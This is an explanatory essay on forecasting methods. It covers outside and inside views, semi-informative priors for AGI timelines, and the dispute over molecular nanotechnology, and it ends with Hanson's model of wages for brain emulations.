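Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, came to think that the term "outside view" did more harm than good. He had summarised the research on forecasting and urged people to take the outside view more often. Two years later he noticed that he and others were using the term for many things that the research had not tested. The table lists the main ones, each with the question about past cases that it could be based on.

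| Practice | Example | Question about past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Comparing AI with other technologies that researchers set out to build | How often did they succeed, and how soon? |
| Trend extrapolation | Extending the growth of world output | How often do trends like this continue? |
| Combining several methods | Giving a persuasive model only half the weight | How accurate have such mixtures been? |
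| Correcting for bias | Adding years because one's friends are excited about AI | How far, and in which direction, have such people been wrong? |
| Deferring to many people | Relying on surveys or markets | How accurate have they been? |
| Distrusting weird ideas | Doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction | How often do claims this strange turn out to be true? |
| Relying on an intuitive prior | "This seems like a rare sort of event" | Often none |

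The experiments on students' deadlines and the tests on construction projects support only the first practice, and only when the past cases are very similar to the new one. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he heard involved a reference class. His main complaint was that the other practices benefited from the first one's good reputation. Someone who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" may have a dataset or may just find the idea odd, and a listener can't tell which without asking.

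The meaning of "inside view" had similarly broadened to cover anything from a detailed causal model to trust in a few admired experts. Trend extrapolation can count as either view. Kokotajlo put one model of when AI will arrive, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, on both of his lists. It looks like an inside view compared with a plain extrapolation of economic growth, and like an outside view compared with the opinion of someone who runs an AI company. He thought each method was appropriate in some situations, but wanted people to name the one they were using.

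One reader objected that most of the practices share a reliance on statistics about similar cases rather than on a model of causes. Someone who defers to experts assumes that experts are usually more accurate than amateurs. Someone can throw away a flyer about a secret cancer cure made from entangled particles without knowing any physics, because strange claims on flyers are nearly always false. The reader also thought that most intellectuals use such reasoning too little, and that dropping the term wouldn't stop others from overusing it.

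The same reader gave an example of a loose class he found useful. Some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached the power of insect brains, so human-level AI should follow once computers matched human brains. But Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that machines of the 1970s were already roughly insect-level, and the roboticist Hans Moravec said something similar about the machines of his own day. If clever people keep getting this impression from very different machines, the impression is weak evidence. Another commenter doubted that Bostrom's remark was a serious measurement, and thought "insect-level" often just meant "pretty dumb".

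The objection explains why people group these practices together, but it does not answer Kokotajlo's complaint about evidence. A statistical question behind a practice helps only if somebody has looked up the answer, and nobody in the argument about insects had counted how often such impressions were wrong. The examples gave a reason to ask for a more careful comparison, but they provided less evidence than a base rate would.

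### Combining several classes and adjusting for causes

If no single class is clearly right, a forecaster can use several. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser proposed making a prediction from each class, weighting the predictions by how relevant the classes seem, and then adjusting the result for any known cause that the classes leave out. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and the fact that she usually likes Asian food. If she has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, she should adjust her forecast, since few of the reviewers had eaten it. Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there is more than one.

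Muehlhauser used the speed of computer processors as an example of a trend that a causal argument should have overruled. For decades, chips had carried out sequential instructions ever faster. The trend had survived several changes in the underlying hardware, so someone who looked only at the record would have expected it to survive the next one, but it stopped around 2004. Muehlhauser thought that someone who knew the physics could have predicted this, because the energy needed for each computation had not fallen as fast as the number of computations per second had risen, and the chips were getting too hot.

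A researcher who looked into the matter for Muehlhauser described the mechanism in the comments. The power that a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Engineers had been able to raise the clock frequency because they lowered the voltage as they made transistors smaller. This also required lowering the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, and each cut of a tenth of a volt increased the current leaking through switched-off transistors about tenfold. By about 2004, the leakage was too great to keep lowering voltages at the old rate, so raising the clock frequency further produced more heat.

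It is less clear whether anyone predicted the end of the trend. One reader suspected hindsight, and another recalled that IBM had planned to reach at least 5 GHz before it gave up on a 4 GHz processor in 2004. A third reader, a software developer, said that people he knew had found the limit obvious. Muehlhauser's researcher then checked the semiconductor industry's official roadmaps. Engineers had described the leakage problem in 1974, and according to a 1995 paper it would stay manageable until 2004. The 2001 roadmap listed it among problems with no known solution. The researcher found warnings that the trend might stop, but nobody who had said that it *would*. The roadmaps published up to 2005 still listed much higher speeds, though they were labelled as targets rather than forecasts.

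Engineers could therefore predict from the causes what the obstacle would be and roughly when they would meet it, but not whether they would find a way around it. They had overcome earlier obstacles, which was a reason to expect them to overcome this one too, so in 2001 a careful forecaster would probably have given real weight to both outcomes.

A forecaster who combines several reference classes still has to use judgement to choose them. One reader asked whether someone who selects and weights several outside views is really taking an inside view. Another answered that the forecaster could fix the selection in advance, for instance by deciding which ten experts to ask before writing the question. That would make it harder to select views that support a preferred answer, but it would not show that the ten experts were the right ones. A third reader, who wanted to apply the method to AI,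 considered giving three-quarters of the weight to Hanson's growth modes and a quarter to specific current trends, but had no idea how to do the part based on current trends.

### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson combined several reference classes to estimate the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI.

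The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed record. After 70 years of failure, it gives the next year a 1/72 chance of success. Further failures lower that chance but never bring it to zero.

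Laplace's rule of succession starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes the chance of AGI 1/2 in the very first year and 91 percent within ten years. These chances are too high for an ambitious research project. If each month counts as a trial, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent, although nothing about the research has changed. Davidson therefore replaced 1/2 with a lower first-year chance, *p*, based on reference classes.

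If *p* is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after *n* years of failure is 1/(N + n). To find the chance that the following *m* years all fail, a forecaster multiplies the chances of failure for each year. Nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success within *m* years = m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

Counting from 1956 to 2026, *n* is 70. For the 20 years to 2046, a first-year chance of 1/2 gives 20/(1 + 70 + 20), or 22 percent. A first-year chance of 1/300, Davidson's preferred figure, gives 20/(299 + 70 + 20), or 5 percent.

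| First-year chance | Chance of success in the first 20 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance of success in the next 20 years, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 29% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but hardly change the forecast of someone who expected the work to take centuries. Davidson concluded that the failure so far can't justify a very low forecast. On this model, anyone who gives AGI a 1 or 2 percent chance in the next two decades must have thought it extremely difficult from the start.

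Davidson used four classes to choose *p*, and he considered all four arguments fairly weak.

- He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he put the first-year chance at 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one.
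- Developments that transformed work and society are very rare. Assuming that there had been two, he set a ceiling of 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. This class had the best data, but he thought it the least relevant.
- Other transformative technologies under development served as a check. If the same method predicted that many of them would arrive within ten years, something was wrong with it. From this he took a ceiling of 1/100.

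He combined these by judgement, without a formula, and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He added that a reasonable person could differ from his individual figures by a factor of three or more. Dividing 1/300 by three lowers the 20-year forecast from 5 percent to 2 percent, while multiplying it by three raises the forecast to 11 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method, also identifies the choice of classes as one of the biggest influences on the answer.

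A forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted years. It rose to 8 percent when each trial was a 1 percent increase in the total work done by researchers, and to 15 percent when it was a 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Research and computing were both growing quickly, so he expected many such trials by 2036. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would cut the chance to about 0.2 percent. Davidson replied that technology advances much faster now, so ancient years should count for far less. After weighting the different versions and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

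A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because the "first trial" at AGI is not a definite event and has no sensible probability. Davidson had a partial answer. He did not believe that research is literally a series of independent trials, and a first-year chance of 1/N can be restated as an even chance of success within N − 1 years. Choosing 1/300 means that a person in 1956 would have given AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving within a century and a 50 percent chance within 299 years. People can argue about those figures without imagining a first trial, though they may still disagree widely.

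The formula deliberately ignores everything that AI systems can do. If *p* is 1/300, the model puts the even-odds date 369 years after 2026, and that date moves further away with each year that passes without AGI. Forecasters who consider the evidence have moved their dates earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that over five years expert forecasts shifted from around mid-century toward the near term. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. In the latest large survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. Sarma and colleagues also point out that too few forecasts of this kind have reached their predicted dates for anyone to check how reliable they are.

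Davidson meant his figure as a prior for people to update on such evidence. The choice of *p* determines how strong the evidence must be to bring a person to even odds. A person who starts at 5 percent for 2046 needs evidence about 18 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. A person who starts from Laplace's 22 percent needs evidence less than four times as likely.

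## If simple designs are hard to engineer, can a complex future be modelled?

Davidson's method leaves out how a technology would work. Eric Drexler, an engineer with a doctorate from MIT, focused on that question for molecular nanotechnology. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he used known physics and chemistry to design bearings, gears, motors and computers with parts a few millionths of a millimetre across, along with factories to build them molecule by molecule. Nobody could make any of these machines, and critics asked why anyone should trust the designs.

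Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, published the record of a debate on this question at the University of Nottingham. One member of the audience, Janine Swarbrick, had just heard a speaker describe a proposed motor as an ordinary electric one. "If it's that simple, why can't you make it?" she asked. Another, Michel Rossi, thought the whole programme looked like a house of cards. Even in a living cell, he said, changing the shape of one protein can affect others hundreds of nanometres away, and nobody had checked the simulations of molecular machines against real ones. Together, such objections amount to an argument:

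1. Even simple devices fail in ways that their designers did not foresee.
2. Future systems will be far more complex than those devices.
3. So theoretical models of future systems deserve little trust.

Experience with small machines supports the premise that simple designs are hard to engineer. Richard Jones, a physicist who took part in the debate, gives an example in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. Engineers already make tiny mechanical devices, such as the acceleration sensors in airbags, but many of these stop working when shrunk towards the nanoscale because their surfaces rub or stick together.

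The claim about complexity is weaker, because a designer can choose to analyse something simple. John Storrs Hall, who worked on software for simulating molecular machines, agreed at the Nottingham debate that people are not clever enough to design the inside of a cell. He preferred gears and bearings because engineers can understand them, even if they are harder to build. Rossi objected that simulations of moving atoms cover a few hundred nanoseconds at most, while many processes in a cell take milliseconds. Hall replied that a molecular machine turning a billion times a second completes a turn in one nanosecond, so a simulation can follow it through whole turns.

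That answer works for ordinary operation but not for rare faults. A bearing that jams once in a billion turns would run smoothly in almost any simulation of a few hundred turns, but in use it would jam after about a second.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the model is meant to show. People discussing a future technology often treat four claims as one, but the difficulty of engineering affects each differently.

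| Claim | Example | What difficulty in engineering implies |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is possible | Some machine could build solid objects by positioning molecules | Little, unless every design faces the same obstacle |
| A given design works | The motor in *Nanosystems* would run | A lot, because one unforeseen fault can stop it |
| It will arrive by a certain date | Someone will build a nanofactory by 2019 | A lot, because finding and fixing faults takes time |
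| It will change society in a certain way | Cheap manufacturing will make wars over resources rarer | Something, through cost and timing, but people's choices matter too |

### Chains and alternatives

If a design has ten parts that must all work, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of working, the design has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, chance of working. But if engineers have three independent routes to the same goal, each with that chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.349)³, or about 72 percent. Judging whether the technology is possible therefore requires the second calculation, while a criticism of one design addresses only the first.

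Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, used this reasoning to answer the objection that one hidden flaw would make a design for a molecular machine worthless. They agreed that some part of any early design would almost certainly fail, but expected engineers to replace it. They used Drexler's example of a system that needs five subsystems, namely a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. Engineers have ten options for each, and every option has an independent 50 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten options for a given subsystem fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the chance that all five subsystems have at least one working option is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5 percent.

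The result depends on the number of options and on how good they are.

| Chance that each option works | One option per subsystem | Three options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 51% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 3% | 57% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 12% |

At the Nottingham debate, Philip Moriarty, a physicist who moves single atoms with microscopes, doubted that engineers would have so many options. He said that of the very many materials available in principle, perhaps only a few would work. Metals, for instance, are a problem because their atoms move around at room temperature.

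The essayist Gwern Branwen argues for counting alternatives in *Technology Forecasting*. Forecasters should keep looking for any system that would work, whereas critics stop once they find one way a system might fail. Critics of the Wright brothers could have shown that their machine would never fly like a bird, but it could fly without doing so. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme pursued several methods in parallel because only one had to succeed. Branwen accepts that a single objection can be decisive if it rests on a law of physics or if every route passes through the same bottleneck. For example, one proposal for selecting human embryos over many generations requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there may be only one good way to do that.

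Branwen's two projects are not a fair sample, because both succeeded and both had enormous budgets. A forecaster would also need to know how often well-funded programmes tried several routes and none worked.

The calculations so far also assume that the routes fail independently. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a shared obstacle that blocks all three, such as friction being much higher than expected. If each route still has a 35 percent chance overall, it must have a 50 percent chance when the obstacle is absent. The probability that at least one works is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.5³), or 61 percent, instead of 72 percent. Adding more such routes could bring it close to 70 percent but never above.

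Within a single design, shared causes have the opposite effect. If ten parts all work when one assumption is true and all fail when it is false, and the assumption is 90 percent likely to be true, the design has a 90 percent chance of working. If the parts were independent, each with a 90 percent chance, that would fall to 35 percent. The result in Drexler's example can therefore vary widely even if each option keeps its 50 percent chance of working. If the ten options for each subsystem succeed or fail together, but the subsystems are independent, the chance of a working system is 3 percent. If everything succeeds or fails together, it is 50 percent. It reaches 99.5 percent only if all the options are independent, so having many alternatives is reassuring only if they rely on different things.

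### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law", and gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the theory of space rockets more than half a century before anyone reached orbit. Tsiolkovsky's main result was an equation:

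speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

A rocket needs to gain roughly 9.4 kilometres per second to reach orbit, counting losses to gravity and air. If its exhaust leaves at 4.4 kilometres per second, its starting mass must be about 8.5 times its final mass. Anyone could calculate this from the rocket equation without knowing how to build a fuel pump. But they could not use the equation to predict whether a particular engine would explode or when a government would pay for one.

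Drexler's method, also called theoretical applied science, works only under certain conditions. Computer scientist Nick Szabo's web page *Theoretical Applied Science* lists them as simple designs, conservative safety margins and mature, well-tested science. The page excludes wormholes because their physics is too new, and breakthroughs in long-range weather forecasting because they would need a theory nobody has yet. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* notes that *Nanosystems* has an appendix on its methodology.

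Safety margins are what allow an explorer to do without an exact model. Consider an arm that has to place a molecule in the right spot while heat makes it shake. For an arm that behaves like a spring, the typical size of the shaking is

√(Boltzmann's constant × temperature ÷ stiffness)

At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so even an arm several times less stiff could place a molecule fairly accurately. Drexler did a similar calculation for the tip of a positioning arm. Jones accepted the framework but thought it established only a necessary condition. In a real machine, the mountings and other parts would shake too, and nobody had simulated a complicated mechanism with all its parts moving.

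The explorer can also choose what to claim. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that his proposal did not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. This restriction is sensible because the claim that a machine can make some useful things needs far less support than the claim that it can make everything.

### When a total is easier to predict than its parts

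Tsiolkovsky could ignore the details of an engine because momentum is conserved whatever the engine's design. Conservation laws and the laws of thermodynamics set limits on whole systems, and a forecaster can rely on these limits without modelling every part.

A total can also be predictable because errors in its parts cancel out. Suppose a machine has 100 parts of similar cost, and the estimate for each is uncertain by 20 percent. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the total is 20 ÷ √100, or 2 percent. If the same mistake affects every estimate, the uncertainty in the total remains 20 percent. Large construction projects run over budget even though their planners estimate hundreds of items separately, partly because the planners are too optimistic about most of them.

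A nanofactory would contain vast numbers of nearly identical parts. Random differences between its bearings would average out, but an error in the formula for friction would apply to all of them. If each bearing gave off ten times as much heat as Drexler calculated, the total heat from a trillion bearings would also be ten times his figure.

Averaging also fails if one bad part can stop the machine, or if small differences grow. Weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given day next July, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow too large. But they can say that July in London will be warmer than January, because that depends on the tilt of the Earth, not on the path of each storm. A result is easier to forecast if it depends on a few stable causes rather than on details that nobody can measure.

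### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. According to the subtitle of his 2001 article in Scientific American, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, people would "never" see such robots. He gave two reasons, which Freitas and Merkle quote and dispute.

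Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a machine would need a finger for each atom to control a chemical reaction, and the fingers would not all fit. In an ordinary reaction, he wrote, 5 to 15 atoms move together in a region about a nanometre wide. His "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would stick to the fingers holding them, so a machine often could not release an atom in the right place.

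Freitas and Merkle replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can hold one still and move the other with a single tip. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had done this at Cornell in 1999 by picking up a carbon monoxide molecule with the tip of a microscope and bonding it to a chosen iron atom. Chemists could also make larger building blocks in solution and leave only the final assembly to machines. Stickiness rules out only some reactions. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, joins amino acids in a programmed order and has neither problem.

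Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in Chemical & Engineering News, in an exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley now argued that controlled chemical synthesis needs water, which would rule out machines of dry diamond. Drexler wrote in a letter that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but none who would endorse that argument for it. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, republished the letter in 2004.

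Smalley had a hard case to make because, as Freitas and Merkle point out, a proof of impossibility has to cover every design, while one feasible design is enough to show that something is possible. They also quote Smalley's remark from 2000 that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong, and that those who call it possible are probably underestimating how long it will take. But a design on paper proves feasibility only if its parts would work. Although the ribosome proves that molecular machines can build proteins, which are soft and work in water, it does not prove that the parts of Drexler's machines would work.

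Jones built his case on this difference. He never claimed that Drexler's designs broke a physical law. In *The future of nanotechnology*, an article for Physics World, he argued that engineers would be working against the physics of small things. Water feels thick to an object a few nanometres across, so drag matters and momentum hardly does. Brownian motion, the constant battering by surrounding molecules, jostles the object and bends its parts. Surface forces are so strong that it would probably stick to the first thing it touched. In place of Newton's rule that force equals mass times acceleration, the motion follows something closer to

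applied force = drag coefficient × velocity + a random force

Living cells exploit these conditions. Random collisions bring proteins together, and sticky patches hold the matching ones in place. ATP synthase, a rotating enzyme that helps supply cells with energy, is more than 95 percent efficient. Jones therefore expected engineers to do better with soft materials and designs borrowed from biology. Hall drew the opposite lesson from the same enzyme, which has a rotor and a shaft. He said that although animals have no wheels, evolution produced rotating machinery at the nanoscale, so mechanical engineering may suit that scale well.

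Drexler's way around the problem was to use stiff materials and seal the machinery inside a vacuum. Jones's six challenges ask whether this would work:

- Small pieces of diamond have a lot of surface, and their outer atoms may rearrange themselves into something like graphite.
- Heat makes parts flex, so they cannot fit together as precisely as gears in an ordinary machine.
- In the cases where Jones could compare them, simulations gave much more friction than the estimates in *Nanosystems*.
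- Drexler's electric motor needs electrons to jump a tiny gap, and the current changes exponentially with the width of the gap.
- The machinery has to take in useful molecules while keeping out water and oxygen almost perfectly.
- Nobody had a convincing plan for getting from existing tools to the first such machine.

In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) responded to a later article by Jones, arguing that these were known research problems and not "showstoppers". They said that gears would be inside sealed housings, that most diamond particles with properly treated surfaces would keep their structure, and that experiments had shown some surfaces slide over each other with very little friction. Jones replied in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity* that each answer relied on something nobody had designed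 or tested. A computer chip can be sealed because only electrical signals go in and out, but a medical robot has to exchange molecules with the blood around it, so its housing needs an opening that admits only the right ones.

Several of the difficulties are also connected, so it is risky to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Friction produces heat, which helps surfaces to rearrange and makes parts shake more, disturbing the gap in the motor. Hall expected well-designed parts to be over 99 percent efficient and a gear to be over 90 percent efficient, but a part at 90 percent wastes ten times as much energy as one at 99 percent. He also expected these machines to handle at least a million times as much power for their size as ordinary ones, so he agreed that a bad design could overheat within milliseconds. If friction were much higher than expected, many alternative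 designs would fail for the same reason.

Jones acknowledged that his objections don't rule out molecular manufacturing. They are stronger against the specific designs. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he wrote that he found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*, but that many vital components were still "black boxes", described by what they should do rather than how they would do it. In the comments on his six challenges, he imagined refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop the technology. He said he would reject it but give the applicants $2 million to spend two years on his questions.

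### Can calculation outweigh a lack of examples?

In *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, Yudkowsky addressed the complaint that nobody had ever seen a nanofactory. He pointed out that before 1903, every case would have supported the claim that all powered flying machines crash. But a theory of aerodynamics that could calculate exactly how the earlier machines had crashed would also have predicted that the Wright brothers' machine would fly. He thought such a precise theory should overrule a loose generalisation from past cases, so anyone who rejects a simulation of a molecular gear must either know of a flaw in the simulation or be inventing new physics.

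Critics did know of flaws in the simulations of large molecular machines. These simulations use a "force field", a set of simple formulas for how atoms push and pull on each other, because solving the equations of quantum mechanics directly would take far too much computation. A critic could therefore doubt the approximation while accepting all of known physics. When Peter Feibelman said at the Nottingham debate that force fields were typically terrible unless somebody had validated them, Hall largely agreed. He said most had been developed for chemistry in solution and gave poor results for his machines. He was writing a new one, but he would not trust his life to it until experiments had confirmed it.

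Yudkowsky's imagined theory of aerodynamics was credible because it explained aircraft crashes that had already happened, but in 2005 there were no failed diamond gears for a simulation to explain. Moriarty said that nobody had even carried out the most basic step, pulling a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface with a tool. David Forrest, who spoke for the proponents, accepted that the laboratory work was still to come, but said that theoretical studies showed the step would work.

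Yudkowsky called his own conclusion "merely a best guess". Nobody had calculated the behaviour of a whole nanofactory atom by atom, so the case for one rested partly on abstract reasoning that could contain a hidden mistake. But he insisted that it was irrational to declare nanomachines impossible without a specific objection.

The US National Research Council came to a similar view in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 review of the federal nanotechnology programme. Its committee accepted that theorists could make calculations about molecular manufacturing. But it found that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast and efficiently they would run, or how many errors they would make. It could not identify the best path for research either, and recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theoretical models. This is the right response to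 a plausible but untested model, because even a small experiment can show which of its assumptions hold.

### What has been built, and what remains open

By 2005 researchers had already built a few nanoscale devices. Alex Zettl's group had made an electric motor with a gold rotor on a carbon nanotube. Others had used a microscope tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface. But as the physicist Michael Roukes had warned in *Plenty of Room Indeed*, being able to move atoms on a prepared surface does not mean being able to build complex structures at will. In 2011, *When will artificial molecular machines start working for us?* reported that chemists could make plenty of molecular switches but very few machines.

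Progress since then has come mostly from chemistry and biology. In 2016 three chemists won the Nobel Prize for molecular machines. A year later David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecule that moves a chemical between two reaction sites and can be programmed to produce any of four products. David Baker's group reported in 2022 that it had designed proteins that fit together as an axle and a rotor. Some progress has also come from the mechanical route. In 2017 Robert Wolkow's group in Alberta used a microscope tip to bond single hydrogen atoms to chosen sites on silicon, at a few degrees above absolute zero. But as of December 2026, nobody is known to have built a nanofactory or a working set of Drexler's diamond machinery.

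These results show that people can design moving parts at the molecular scale and control some reactions mechanically. They fit Jones's expectation that soft machines would come first, but they don't show that hard ones are impossible, since engineers could still find ways around the friction and the heat.

The results are the strongest evidence against some forecasts of timing. Freitas and Merkle noted in 2004 that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated machine that could copy itself, a set of wooden blocks made in 1957, and the first automatic one. Biologists had assembled a living amoeba from parts of others in 1970 and 1974. Adding 45 years to those dates gave 2015 to 2019 for the first molecular assembler. This was an outside view based on a single past case, and there was little reason to expect assemblers to follow the same schedule as wooden blocks. The Center for Responsible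 Nanotechnology, an advocacy group that Jones quotes, had also said it was plausible that a fabricator would be built within a decade.

Proponents can answer that hardly anyone has tried. Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2008 that there had been "zero years" of intense research on diamond nanomachines. If so, the lack of a nanofactory is weak evidence about how hard it is to build. Davidson's forecast changed for the same reason when he counted research effort instead of years. Jones objected that researchers had done a huge amount of work on directly related problems, and noted that more than 1,300 papers had cited a 1990 paper on moving single atoms across a surface. He also thought the field lacked funding because very few scientists believed the idea could work. Scientists' doubts are some evidence against the idea, though only a small minority of them had read *Nanosystems*.

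Hanson largely accepted the physics of nanotechnology but rejected the timing. He thought little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, but found almost nothing in it about how fast the technology would develop. In *My Critique Of Drexler* he guessed that in 27 years the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology, with no sign of acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. At a constant pace, his figures give between 63 and 243 years. These estimates depend on a guess about how much progress is left, which nobody can measure before knowing what the remaining steps are. The philosopher Karl Popper made a broader version of this point about all future knowledge.

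One of Hanson's readers replied that the estimate made sense if human minds did the work, but that progress could accelerate if machine intelligence took over much of it. In 2007, by contrast, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay had thought nanotechnology was closer than artificial intelligence. He compared nanotechnology to flight in about 1900 and AI to flight in 1200, because nobody understood intelligence and existing methods were not getting closer to it. When another reader asked years later whether he still agreed, he said no. AI has since advanced much further than molecular manufacturing, so his ranking was wrong even though his reasons had sounded sensible.

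Hanson was more critical of Drexler's claims about society. Drexler expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and to make people so rich that they would have little reason to fight over resources. Hanson found no argument for the suddenness except that a finished nanofactory would work quickly. He noted that modern jets can circle the world in a couple of days, but that this did not allow the first industrial nation to conquer it. He also doubted that people would ever feel they had enough. Even if Drexler's calculations about bearings and motors were all correct, they would not necessarily support either prediction.

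## How far can a detailed model of a technology's impact be trusted?

Hanson, who had criticised Drexler's claims about society, made detailed social predictions of his own in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that people will one day be able to copy human brains into computers, and used standard economics and social science to predict what would follow. He calls a copied mind an "em", short for emulation. In a talk about the book, he compared the idea to the emulators that run old software on new machines without anyone having to understand how it works. Copying a brain would take cheap parallel computers, detailed scans of individual brains and good models of how brain cells work. He thought all three might plausibly be ready within about a century.

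### From cheap copying to wages

A company that needs a thousand programmers today has to find a thousand people. With ems, it could find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. Anyone with enough hardware could supply more of any skill, so competition would push wages down to the cost of running one more worker. Hanson's description of that cost to Gizmodo amounts to

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + extra payoff

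The extra payoff is the amount needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same type of job. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hardware costs $5,000 a year, training costs $200,000 and the extra payoff is $500. If 10,000 copies share the training cost and each works for a year, the wage is $5,520. If only ten copies share it, the wage is $25,500. Low wages therefore depend on both mass copying and cheap hardware.

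Hanson calls this outcome "Malthusian" in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. For an em, subsistence means the rent on its hardware. Humans could not live on such wages, but those with savings could live on investments in a very fast-growing economy. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson's baseline is an economy that doubles at least once a month, which would make it about 17 million times larger after two years. He based this partly on his series of past growth modes and partly on the one to three months that factories now take to produce machines worth as much as the ones they contain.

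The wage argument has several weak points. Hanson agrees that minimum-wage laws could keep pay higher. "Near subsistence" is vague, and the blog Bayesian Investor points out that wages 50 percent above subsistence would mean a very different life from wages 1 percent above it. Dourado, in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, doubts that people would want so many ems. They might feel obliged to care about the welfare of a trillion workers, and they would gain little in return if simpler AI had already made labour cheap.

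Hanson's conclusion about wages could hold even if nobody ever emulates a human brain. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about human wages in a world with artificial general intelligence. New technology could keep wages up for a while by making workers more productive, but in the long run scarce land and energy would probably push wages below subsistence.

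Hanson's more detailed predictions are less secure. He describes how ems will work, rest, fall in love and swear, often by assuming that they will do what people do. For example, he cites research finding that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores it ten times as fast. From this he infers that workers need about a tenth of the day for breaks, and that many em tasks will last about an hour.

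Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that if employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people, as Hanson also expects, they would surely pick the most robot-like, such as humble workaholics with little personal life. He argued that most of the book's human detail would then be roughly the opposite of the truth. In his review on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander expected employers to alter the copies too, for instance with simulated stimulants that stopped their minds from wandering. Both objections start from the competition that lowers wages in Hanson's model. If it is strong enough to push pay down to the cost of hardware, it may also remove the human habits that the rest of the book relies on.

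### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Hanson presents his forecast as a description of what would happen if certain assumptions were true. If they are, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations. Without assuming they are true, he expects it to inform at least 10 percent. If these figures are treated as exact and the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, the implied chance that the assumptions hold is about one in three (0.1 ÷ 0.3). If the analysis would still inform 5 percent of situations when they fail, the implied chance is 20 percent.

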